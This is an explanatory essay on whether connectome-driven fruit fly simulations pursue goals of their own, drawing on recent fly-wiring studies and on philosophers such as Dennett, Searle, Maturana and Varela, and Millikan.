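# Do simulated brains and organisms have goals, and whose goals are they?

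## What a brain simulation is, and what it would mean for one to have a goal

A brain simulation is software that reproduces some features of a nervous system: its cells, the connections between them, and the signals those connections carry. Researchers have written such programs for worms, zebrafish larvae, fruit flies and pieces of mouse brain. The fruit fly is the usual subject because it is the most complex animal whose central nervous system has been completely mapped. In the newer fly simulations, the software nervous system also has a jointed body inside a physics program. This body walks around a simulated world and senses what it finds there.

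Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated the wiring of one female fly as a network of 172,433 model neurons and used it to control such a body. The simulated fly walked through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls, and on average it reached about 30 of them. Anyone watching would say that it was looking for food. They might say the same of the animated fly drinking from a small bowl in a video by the company Eon Systems, described in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. It is harder to say what was looking. Perhaps it was the network, or the network and the body together. Perhaps the female fly wanted food when she was alive, and the program still wants it. Or perhaps nothing in the computer seeks anything, and only the researchers had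 a goal. Sorting out these possibilities takes some knowledge of what goes into the program and some care with the word "goal".

### What a connectome records and what it omits

A neuron is a cell that adds up electrical input from other cells. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, which travels along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the spike usually releases a chemical that pushes the next neuron towards its own threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a large table in which the entry in row i and column j is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and a plus or minus sign can mark excitation or inhibition.

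Making the map destroys the animal, because its nervous system has to be sliced up. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates and colleagues (2026) cut the nervous system of a female fly into 7,010 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced the cells, and 155 people then spent about three and a half years correcting its mistakes. The resulting map, BANC, covers a brain of roughly 140,000 neurons and a nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, of roughly 20,000. Some 1,300 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the equivalent map for a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone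 mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. These maps still have gaps. In BANC, only 18% of the synapses that the software found have an identified cell on both sides.

This kind of map also leaves out other information. It counts synapses but doesn't record their strength or speed. It omits most electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one cell to the next, and this can stop a simulated circuit from working. For example, the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, drives the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through electrical synapses. Minnick and colleagues found only 13 chemical synapses between the two, about half a per cent of the motor neuron's input, and in their simulation the signal didn't reach the motor neuron until they added a connection by hand. The map also omits chemical modulation, in which substances change how whole circuits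 respond without changing the wiring.

A connectome can include neurons that respond to hunger or thirst, but it doesn't record how hungry or thirsty the fly was or what any of its neurons were doing. Function also need not match anatomy closely. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* notes that researchers have documented mismatches between the two in flies and roundworms.

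### Once round the loop

Animals sense the results of their own movements. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes behaviour as the product of two connected feedback loops, one between nervous system and body and one between body and surroundings. A closed-loop simulation has the same arrangement. The simulated brain moves a body, and the movement changes what the brain senses next. Building one takes many decisions. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) closed a loop around both the female and the male map and kept a register of about 150 numbered assumptions.

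The loop starts in the world, where a researcher decides what is present and what counts as food. Minnick and colleagues define food as a place that gives off an odour. Muñoz Arias also laid out patches that the fly could taste.

A simulation also needs sensory input, so someone has to write a rule that converts the odour at a given spot into spikes in particular neurons. Minnick and colleagues' rule drives the smell receptors at a fixed total rate, so the network does not have to handle differences in odour strength. Muñoz Arias let the leg sensors fire at up to 200 spikes per second and calls this figure a guess, but the result depended on it, since the leg reflex under study did not appear at 100 spikes per second.

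Inside the network, both teams used a simple model neuron that Philip Shiu and colleagues had applied to the fly brain in 2024. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises and falls with input, leaks back towards rest, and triggers a spike at −45. All neurons share the same constants. The strength of a connection is

s × n × w,

where n is the number of synapses, s is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and w is a single weight for the whole nervous system. The wiring does not supply w. Shiu and colleagues set it at 0.275 millivolts so that sugar input would drive the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. Muñoz Arias used 0.275 for the female and 0.18 for the male, the largest values at which the sugar response stayed selective. A feeding response thus served to tune the network before anybody asked whether the simulated fly feeds. The worry has limits, because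 Shiu and colleagues also showed that their results survive a 30% change in the weight.

The readout turns neural activity into movement, and the researcher chooses which neurons it uses and how. Minnick and colleagues let six pools of leg motor neurons set the size of the steps, while the body model supplies the stepping pattern. For turning, their rule itself compares the odour on the left and right, then multiplies the difference by a number called the valence. The network supplies the valence through the output of its mushroom body, the part of the insect brain that learns which odours to approach or avoid. The valence is positive for approach and negative for avoidance. The sensory rule and the readout together form the interface between network and body.

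Modellers also have to make choices about the body. Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out that modellers often leave the force a command produces as a free parameter, because it is so hard to measure in an animal. Some bodies also need a stand-in controller, an engineered program that does a job the simulated wiring doesn't. Muñoz Arias could not get coordinated six-legged walking out of either map, and so used a stand-in that descending neurons could command. Driven by the male wiring through this controller, the body walked at 14 millimetres per second with one type of simulated actuator and at 5 with a pair of model muscles.

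Movement then changes what the sensors detect, which closes the loop. A simulation can leave some senses out of this loop. Muñoz Arias, for example, computed the visual scenes for a fly standing still and replayed them to one that was walking, so walking did not change what the fly saw.

### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of physical detail, and so behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

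Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. New situations are therefore the best way to tell an emulation from an imitation. The difference matters for goals because a simulation could reproduce every step of a fly's walk to food without containing anything that corresponds to the fly's appetite.

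The phrase "at a chosen level" leaves room for disagreement about where a given model falls. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions, and current fly networks score unevenly. They use a real connectome and include nearly all the neurons, but they treat each neuron as a single point without branches, which is one step below the most detailed grade. They get the lowest grade for chemical modulation, and also for plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, unless researchers add it. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, no model of any species scored highly on all seven dimensions.

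### Three meanings of "goal"

Goal-like behaviour is behaviour that reaches the same outcome from different starting points and corrects for disturbance, whatever produces it. For example, a marble dropped anywhere in a mixing bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there if nudged, although nothing in the marble specifies the bottom.

An internal goal is a state inside a system that specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. A thermostat's setting is one example. If someone turns the dial from 18 degrees to 21, the thermostat uses the same heater to bring the room to the new temperature.

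A system's own goal is one whose success or failure matters to the system itself and not only to an observer or designer. A thirsty walker looking for a tap has such a goal, because things go badly for the walker if there is no tap. If a boiler breaks down, the people in the house are cold, but it is hard to see how the thermostat is any worse off.

Everyday language doesn't distinguish between these. Tugby (2024) lists heat-seeking missiles and thermostats as goal-directed, alongside a falcon hunting its prey and a kidney regulating the water in the blood. There is also a respected tradition that treats feedback as central, and *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is its classic statement. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that the essay grew out of wartime work on a machine for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell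 arrived. That work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its current state and a target. A thermostat easily meets that definition. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, draws a sharper division between passive things, which laws and outside forces govern, and systems that direct themselves towards goals. A program that simulates a fly's wiring does not fit neatly into either category.

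The three meanings call for different evidence. Establishing goal-like behaviour only requires starting the fly somewhere else, or pushing it off course, and seeing where it ends up. Establishing an internal goal requires finding the state that specifies the outcome, changing it, and checking that what the fly pursues changes too. Philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence of an own goal. Some doubt that the question arises even for living animals. In the debate published as *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), David McFarland challenged the need for any concept of goal-directed behaviour in the scientific study of animals, and if he was right, the living fly had no goals for a simulation to inherit.

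### Sugar and survival

Natural selection favoured flies that survived and left offspring, but it does not follow that a fly aims at either. From one moment to the next, a fly pursues sugar, water, a mate, or an escape from a looming shadow. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, draw a related distinction between what they call survival goals, such as supplying the body's tissues with nutrition, and markers for those goals. In their account, the markers start and stop actions, rather than the goals themselves. Sweetness, for instance, is a marker for energy, but diet cola tastes sweet and supplies almost none.

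The organisation of the fly's nervous system is consistent with this. Bates and colleagues grouped the neurons that run between the brain and nerve cord by their connections, and tentatively linked many of the groups to behaviours such as feeding, escape, walking, grooming and reproduction. The reproductive group influences the uterus and related organs but, as far as anyone can tell, does not keep track of descendants.

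For this reason, a copy of the nervous system could inherit the animal's pursuits without representing what they are for. In the fly, cells on the mouthparts that taste sugar connect through relay neurons to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. Selection explains why that pathway exists, since ancestors that had it presumably ate better, but the pathway works without reference to that history. If someone copies it into software and applies simulated sugar, the simulated proboscis extends, as it did in all five runs that Muñoz Arias made with each map. The program doesn't need to represent calories or offspring. It is less clear whether the copy has inherited a pursuit or just a reflex that used to serve one, because a living fly's interest in sugar depends on when it last ate, which a map of connections does not record.

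### Where a simulation's goals could come from

If a simulated fly does pursue a goal, that goal could come from four sources. One is the individual fly whose brain was imaged, including whatever she had learned. But flies learn to avoid an odour by weakening certain synapses in the mushroom body, and a map that counts synapses may not show this weakening. It is also hard to attribute a difference between two simulations to the two animals. Muñoz Arias found that the male wiring made the body back away from a touch on the antenna and the female wiring did not, but warns that with only one animal of each sex, the effect of sex cannot be separated from individual variation or errors in reconstruction.

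The evolutionary history of the species is another candidate, and a strong one for flies. Mineault notes that patterns of connection are very similar from one fly brain to the next, and that the fly's wiring provides some of what learning provides in the mammalian cortex. A scan of one fly may therefore capture mostly what all flies share.

The researchers are a source of goals wherever they made a choice in the loop and when they describe the result. A goal they write into the system or attribute to it is an imputed goal.

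Some projects train a controller based on the brain's wiring instead of running the wiring as it stands. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the connectome as the layout of a controller that learns to move a fly's body. Researchers often train controllers with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller until its behaviour earns a high score on a formula called the reward function. They choose the formula, but they may not foresee what the controller will do to score well on it.

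A single behaviour can have several of these sources at once. When the simulated fly extends its proboscis to sugar, the signal follows a pathway that natural selection shaped and one particular fly grew. Shiu and colleagues chose the synaptic strength because it made the motor neuron for this movement respond.

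## Philosophical arguments about when a goal belongs to the system itself

The simulated fly that Minnick and colleagues placed among 32 odour sources shows goal-like behaviour, since it navigated around walls to reach most of them. Whether the goal is its own is partly a philosophical question, because people can agree about everything the program does and still disagree about the answer. Some philosophers think the goal is the fly's own if assuming the fly has it successfully predicts its behaviour. Others think a program is not the kind of thing that can want anything, or that only a system that must act to keep existing has goals of its own.

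### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about systems that we predict by crediting them with beliefs. He defended the idea at length in *True Believers* (1981), which compares three methods of prediction. The physical stance starts from what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. An observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

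According to Dennett, all it takes for a system to have beliefs and desires is that we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing them to it. On this view, a system's goal is whichever goal is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behavior.

An obvious objection is that the method works on everything. Dennett tries it on a lectern, supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett rules it out because everyone already knew it would do nothing, and he had made up the belief and the desire to fit.

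A scripted fly fails for much the same reason. Suppose an animator makes a film in which a fly crosses a table and drinks from a bowl. The claim that it wants the sugar fits every frame, but anyone who has seen the film once can predict the second showing without that claim. If the animator puts the same movements into an interactive program and a player moves the bowl, the fly will still cross the table and make drinking movements where the bowl used to be. Minnick and colleagues' fly does better, because assuming it is after the odour predicts its path in arenas that nobody scripted.

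Dennett is willing to credit a thermostat with a few beliefs and desires, but he points out that they are about very little. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing inside it concerns heat in particular. The thermostat could be given an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition would make it harder to move the device to another task without rebuilding it, and more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the particular room it heats. Dennett thinks that real beliefs don't suddenly appear at any point in this process.

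By this measure, the simulated fly is closer to the thermostat than to the insect. The odour in the simulation is a set of numbers assigned to places in the arena. The researchers could relabel those numbers "warmth" and have a heat-seeking fly without changing the program's calculations. A living fly has more ways of noticing the difference. For example, it would not start to drink if it arrived at a warm spot and tasted no sugar.

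### Are the patterns really there?

If goals come from a method of prediction, they may exist only for observers who need the method. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could calculate every human movement from the particles involved. They would no more need to attribute goals to us than engineers need to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss a fact about the world. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move on the telephone to order 500 shares in General Motors, but not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

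In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett supplied a test for when a pattern is real: there must be some description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, even if nobody has found it. He uses pictures made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones and random errors spoil the result to varying degrees. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to give the rule and then correct the errors. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, information theory puts the average cost of the corrections at about 900 × H(p) bits, where

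H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the corrections take about 730 bits, so the short rule and its corrections together still take fewer than the full 900. If half are wrong, the corrections alone take 900 bits, and there is no pattern left to find.

A complete record of a simulated fly's joints and position would fill a large file. We couldn't reconstruct that record from the description "it goes to the odour", but we could use the description to predict where the body ends up, and for Minnick and colleagues' fly we would nearly always be right. Dennett counts such inexact descriptions as legitimate. People often accept some errors in exchange for a prediction they can make in their heads.

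Dennett also uses an example that is itself a simulation, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a working computer out of them, with roughly ten trillion cells. Dennett imagines such a computer running a chess program. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to all those cells through many thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method is enormously quicker and usually right. So for Dennett the configuration is trying to achieve checkmate, although it consists only of cells turning on and off in a program.

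On Dennett's account, the simulated fly does pursue odours, even though it runs on a computer. The account is less helpful for deciding exactly what the fly pursues. If the researchers have defined food as whatever gives off the smell, "it wants food" and "it wants a strong smell" predict the same walk. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may work equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. He would also see no separate question of whether the goal is the fly's own. On his view, any two systems that behave alike in all circumstances have the same goals, however they work inside.

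### Two animats with the same score

Albantakis (2017) disagrees in *A Tale of Two Animats*, and describes a case in which animats perform equally well but differ internally. Her animats are artificial organisms in a simulated world measuring 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat can move one unit sideways at each step. It has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain contains at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Each element is on or off and follows a fixed logical rule, and an artificial genome encodes the rules and the connections.

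The animats in the first generation had no connections. After each generation, the program copied animats with random mutations, favouring those that had handled the most blocks correctly. Albantakis and her colleagues ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations each, and 13 reached a perfect score.

"It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes these 13 without error. It is also the rule that the experimenters wrote into the selection procedure. Albantakis asks whether the description corresponds to anything in the animat. One way to look is to measure how much the brain represents about its surroundings:

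R = H(E : M | S).

R is the information that the internal states M share with features of the environment E, such as the size of a block, after accounting for the current sensor readings S. By this measure a camera represents nothing, because it only copies what is in front of it. In a similar task, larger animats with ten hidden elements reached an R of only about 0.6 bits, less than the one bit in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They apparently managed without representing much of the task internally. In Albantakis's view, even a high R would not have settled whether a goal belonged to the animat itself, because the investigator chooses which features to look for, and a correlation with them need not affect what the animat does.

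She therefore looks at how the elements act on one another. In seven of the 13 perfect lineages, signals run only one way, from the sensors towards the motors, while the other six have loops. In the looped brain she examines, two hidden elements influence each other.

Albantakis explains why this matters using integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed as a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ, is roughly the information about a system's own past and future states that is lost when the system is cut in two where the cut does the least damage. A one-way network has a Φ of zero because it always contains some part that the rest does not affect. Albantakis concludes that the one-way brain is a cascade of switches and that any boundary drawn around it is arbitrary. The two looped elements, by contrast, form a single thing with its own boundary. She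 treats being a single thing as necessary for having goals but doesn't claim that it is enough. The looped pair has at most three mechanisms (each element and the two together), and she thinks real goals would take an enormous number.

Part of this result doesn't depend on integrated information theory. The scores and wiring show that perfect performance doesn't reveal whether a controller contains a loop, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn how a system is organised by watching it. But the step from "contains a loop" to "exists as an entity in its own right" comes entirely from the theory. Someone who rejects the theory can conclude only that one of the two small controllers feeds back on itself. Albantakis also grants that a one-way network could do any task if it had enough elements and time. When she and her colleagues made the task harder, the animats evolved more integrated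 brains, but this may only mean that loops are an efficient way to store information.

The theory also poses a problem for simulations, including this one. The fly's wiring is full of loops, so it would not fail as the one-way animat does. But Albantakis requires information to exist in physical mechanisms whose states affect one another. A computer's physical mechanisms are circuits that fetch, change and store numbers, and their layout is the same whether the computer is simulating a fly or running a spreadsheet. If Φ belongs to the circuits, the looped animat was no more of an entity than the one-way animat, because both were software.

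### The brain simulator and the storm

John Searle had already denied, on different grounds, that running a program could be enough. *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) asks the reader to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules to match the characters by their shapes, and passes out other characters that are excellent answers. He does everything a computer running a program does, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a program cannot by itself produce understanding or any other state directed at things in the world, which would include desires and intentions.

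Searle considers a reply very close to what fly researchers now do, in which the program simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In his response, the man in the room operates a vast system of water pipes in which each junction stands for a synapse. He opens and closes valves as the book directs, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone suggests that they understand it together, Searle answers that the man could memorise the whole system and operate it in his imagination, and still not understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

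A clerk could run the simulated fly the same way, using the table of synapses, a sheet of 172,433 running totals, and instructions for adding and subtracting millivolts. Whenever a total passed the threshold, the clerk would write down a spike and adjust the totals of the neurons it reaches. Eventually the sheets would describe a walk to an odour source, but it is hard to believe that anything in the office had wanted to go there. Defenders of simulation answer that the clerk is only one part of the system, so nobody should expect the clerk to want it. Searle thinks this reply assumes what they need to prove.

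Searle argues that a body doesn't help either. If the Chinese characters came from a robot's camera and the man's replies moved its legs, he would still be doing the same job. Searle does admit that a robot with a simulated brain and thoroughly humanlike behaviour would convince everyone, including him, that it had mental states, until they found out how it worked. He thinks we can be confident that dogs and apes have mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

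In his best-known comparison, Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of wanting to involve any wanting. He thinks an artificial brain would have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a natural one. But he doesn't identify those powers, beyond suggesting that they depend on biochemistry in the way that making milk does. This is a serious gap, because it leaves no way to test whether a simulated fly has them.

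### What survives being simulated

Functionalists hold that a state is a desire because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. They think the rainstorm is a badly chosen example. A simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet because no water comes out of the computer, but a simulated pocket calculator gives correct answers to real sums. Control seems to be like calculation in this respect. If an engineer simulates a thermostat and connects the program to a real heater, the room stays warm. So if a goal is a state that steers behaviour towards an outcome, a program that reproduces the steering would have the goal rather than merely depict it.

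Searle would accept the point about sums. He writes that his desk adding machine could calculate but had no mental states. The two sides can therefore agree that simulated control is real control and still disagree about whether having a goal requires anything more.

Functionalism also gives less support for attributing goals to present simulations than it first appears to, because a program inherits only the control that it reproduces. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the network supplies the valence, but the researchers wrote the turning rule themselves. Something in the computer does steer, although a good part of that mechanism has no counterpart in the fly's wiring.

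The arena contains no sugar, which raises the question of what the simulated fly steers towards. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects that have effects. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, argues that if Chalmers is right about virtual reality, the same must be true of the objects in scientific simulations. The odour sources would then be real things that the fly could reach. Champagne (2026), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, rejects Chalmers's conclusion.

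A goal does not need a real target, however. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a migrating bird that flies to its usual breeding ground after a change in climate has made it uninhabitable. The bird still has a goal. It also stands to lose a great deal by flying there, and it is not clear that a simulated fly has anything to lose.

### Having something to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas, writing in the 1960s, distinguished organisms from other things by what they must do to keep existing. A stone goes on existing if it is left alone, but an organism falls apart if it stops taking in matter and energy. The organism therefore has needs, and events can be good or bad for it.

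The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more precise in the 1970s and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. A system is autopoietic if its processes continually produce the components that carry out those processes, and in doing so mark the system off from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell, which makes enzymes that build its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. Such a system is precarious, meaning that each of its processes would run down if the others stopped supporting it.

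Autopoiesis alone is all or nothing. A cell either holds together or it doesn't, so by this criterion it can't be doing slightly badly. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a requirement in 2005, adaptivity. An adaptive system can register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to move away before it reaches them. A bacterium that swims towards sugar while it still has energy in reserve is adaptive in this sense.

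Barandiaran and Rama argue that an account of goals needs a standard that a system can fail to meet. Many scientists describe a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends, as a marble tends towards the bottom of a bowl. But if a goal were only that, nothing could ever fail. Wherever an animal ended up would count as its goal, and since all animals end up dead, the main goal of every animal would be to die. Self-maintenance provides such a standard. The rest of the body depends on the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate, so a heart can pump badly.

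They also set three conditions for goal-directed behaviour. The action must begin in relation to the goal. While it lasts, the animal must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. How it ends must depend on whether it worked. The animal moves on if it has succeeded, and otherwise keeps trying or gives up in favour of something else. A simulated fly that finds its way round a wall meets the second condition, but the third is harder to meet. It isn't met if the program simply halts when the body touches the odour source, because success then doesn't affect what the fly does.

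### An energy store that ends the run

It would be easy to give a simulated fly something to lose, at least on paper. Let E be its store of energy, and update it at every step:

E(t + 1) = E(t) − c + f(t),

where c is the cost of staying alive for one step and f(t) is the energy in any food that the body is touching. When E falls to zero, the run ends.

In the simplest version, the program uses E only in the line that stops the run. The model neurons fire the same way whether the energy store is full or almost empty. If the programmer deletes that line, the simulated fly will keep walking even with an energy of minus 500. Reaching zero matters to the researcher, who gets no more data, and it would affect a training procedure that rewarded long runs. A living fly needs no such line, because when its fuel runs out, the molecular pumps that keep its neurons charged stop working.

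A programmer could also add a simple form of adaptivity by letting some of the neurons detect E, so that the fly searches harder as the store runs down. The programmer could make the fly precarious inside the simulation by making its parts depend on the store. For example, connections might fade unless the fly spent energy repairing them, so a fly that missed too many meals would lose the ability to find food.

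Whether that would be enough depends on how strictly one interprets the theory. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, distinguish two things that researchers call autonomy. Behavioural autonomy means that a robot or program acts without the experimenter's direct guidance. Constitutive autonomy means that a system creates and maintains its own identity under precarious conditions. Simulated agents usually have only behavioural autonomy, because the experimenter decides beforehand which parts of the program count as the agent. This is also true of the fly with the energy store, since a person decided that its neurons, its body and the number representing its energy belong together, and nothing the fly does makes them a single system.

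Froese and Di Paolo suggest a way round the difficulty. Researchers could stop labelling anything as an agent in advance, search for a simulated medium in which self-maintaining things might form, and then check in each case whether any have. They tried this with their own model and concluded that the model did not meet all the criteria. Simpler attempts go back to 1974, when Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe modelled autopoiesis on a grid of cells.

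Other philosophers think that no simulation could have goals of its own. As Froese and Di Paolo report, Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues in San Sebastián hold that the most basic kind of autonomy requires chemistry. Molecules react because of their own properties, and new combinations of them can do new things, whereas the elements of a program are inert and do only what the program makes them do. On this view, even the fly with fading connections is only a model of something precarious, because none of the computer's own parts are in danger while it calculates the fly's starvation.

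A less demanding possibility is that the nervous system's activity, which has its own organisation, might maintain itself, even though the nervous system depends on metabolism to build and feed it. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which water deepens and which then channels more of the water. Acting on a habit likewise strengthens the connections that produce it. They think that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but that a whole web of habits that support one another could have an identity to preserve. This version looks more promising for a brain simulation, because such a program reproduces patterns of activity. However, the simulated connections must change with use, because habits can neither form nor fade in a network with fixed synapses.

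### Machines that repair themselves

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that even ordinary machines could maintain themselves. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, he imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it collapses if the power fails. When it detects a damaged part, it orders a replacement, checks that the new part is compatible and installs it. It can replace a faulty processor while running on spare ones. A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings, and the robot finds and mends any cracks.

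Schwitzgebel thinks engineers could in principle build all of this. Getting parts from a supplier need not count against the robot, since people also rely on vitamins that their bodies can't make. The robot could also renew itself continuously, as a living body does, if it worked in acid that constantly ate away its shell and so had to keep applying fresh lacquer. Maturana and Varela wrote that the organisation of a machine does not specify what its components are made of, and he takes this to mean that they might have agreed with him.

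He is arguing against the claim that machines cannot be conscious because they are not autopoietic, and he doesn't think consciousness requires autopoiesis. But the example also shows how hard it is to set the right standard for having goals. Schwitzgebel suggests that even his desktop computer might qualify. It draws power to maintain its electrical state, checks itself for errors, repels viruses, and occasionally prompts him to buy a new part. If the account counts that as having goals of its own, most people will find it too permissive. Its defenders could insist on self-production at every level from the cell upwards, as in animals. They would then have to explain why a robot that works hard to keep itself intact has no stake in the result merely because its components are not alive.

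The account may also be too restrictive, since animals pursue things that don't help them survive. A male fruit fly uses energy on courtship that he could have used for feeding. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of it. Barandiaran and Rama can account for the fly, because they think the self that an animal maintains includes all of its interconnected behaviour, of which courtship is a part. The bee is harder to account for, because stinging usually ends her behaviour along with her metabolism.

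Suppose somebody installed a fly's wiring in Schwitzgebel's robot and connected the robot's sensors to the appropriate neurons. The robot would need sunlight and spare parts to keep running, but the wiring might still turn it towards the smell of fruit, which it couldn't use. If goals come from self-maintenance, the robot's own goals would be light and repair, and its attraction to fruit would be left over from an animal with a different body and needs.

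## Philosophical arguments about inheriting goals through evolution, copying or design

Calling the robot's attraction to fruit a leftover from the fly appeals to history, because none of the robot's current needs explains it. Many philosophers of biology think history determines what a part of an animal is for. In their view, its function is whatever such parts did in the animal's ancestors that explains why the part still exists. If they are right, finding out what goals a simulated fly has requires knowing where its wiring came from and why people copied it, as well as watching what it does.

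### What the sugar neurons are for

The sugar-sensing taste neurons on a fly's mouthparts make the fly extend its proboscis to feed, use energy and give off a little heat. Only the first effect helps to explain why flies have these neurons, because triggering feeding helped the fly's ancestors to survive and breed. On the selected-effects account, the neurons' function is therefore to trigger feeding, and the heat is a side effect.

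In 1991, Karen Neander defined the function of a body part as what parts of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Ruth Millikan's broader notion of a "proper function" also covers words, tools and customs. In *Biofunctions* (Millikan, 2002), she explains that "proper" means "one's own", as in Latin, and is not a term of praise. She also thinks that a biological part never has just one proper function. The sugar neurons make a motor neuron fire, which extends the proboscis, which brings in sugar, which fuels the fly, and each of these effects is a function of the sugar neurons.

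The account's main advantage is that it explains how a part can fail to perform its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. If a part's function were just whatever it can do now, pumping would not be that heart's function, and its inability to pump would not count as a failure.

A heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't pursue anything, so having a function is not enough for having a goal. Teleosemantics, a family of theories that Millikan, Neander and David Papineau helped to develop, links the two by holding that what a mental state is about depends on functions. If the sugar signal exists because it triggered feeding when there was food, the signal is about food, and it misrepresents when a sweetener without calories sets it off. Hunger is likewise directed at food because it led the animals that passed it on to get food. A simulation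 that inherited these functions could therefore inherit states directed at food, but if it inherited only the wiring, the same activity might not be about anything.

### Does scanning count as reproduction?

Millikan set out rough conditions for having a proper function in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). An item can qualify by reproduction if

1. it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items;
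2. those items actually performed the function, partly because of the properties that the copy shares with them;
3. the copy exists because they performed it.

A newly hatched fly's sugar pathway meets all three conditions. The simulated pathway easily meets the first, because the scan traces the adult wiring directly, whereas a fly inherits genes and has to grow its neurons afresh. If one neuron in the original had contacted a different neighbour, the table of synapses would contain a different entry. The simulated pathway also seems to meet the second condition, because the pattern of connections that the software reproduces is part of what enabled the living pathway to feed flies.

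The third is harder. The software exists, in a loose sense, because the pathway fed flies, since if the fly's ancestors had starved there would have been no fly to slice. But a museum's plastic model of a proboscis passes the same test, and nobody thinks the model is for drinking. It copies a shape that helped flies drink, and without that drinking there would have been no proboscis to copy.

Millikan's later account is stricter. It requires that a lineage survived because having the trait correlated with producing the effect, so that the trait won out over actual competitors. Copies of a fly simulation do not compete for food. Researchers keep the ones that are useful as models. Shiu and colleagues' tuning of the synaptic weight was a kind of selection for extending the proboscis, but they chose the weight because it made the network resemble a fly, not because it provided nourishment.

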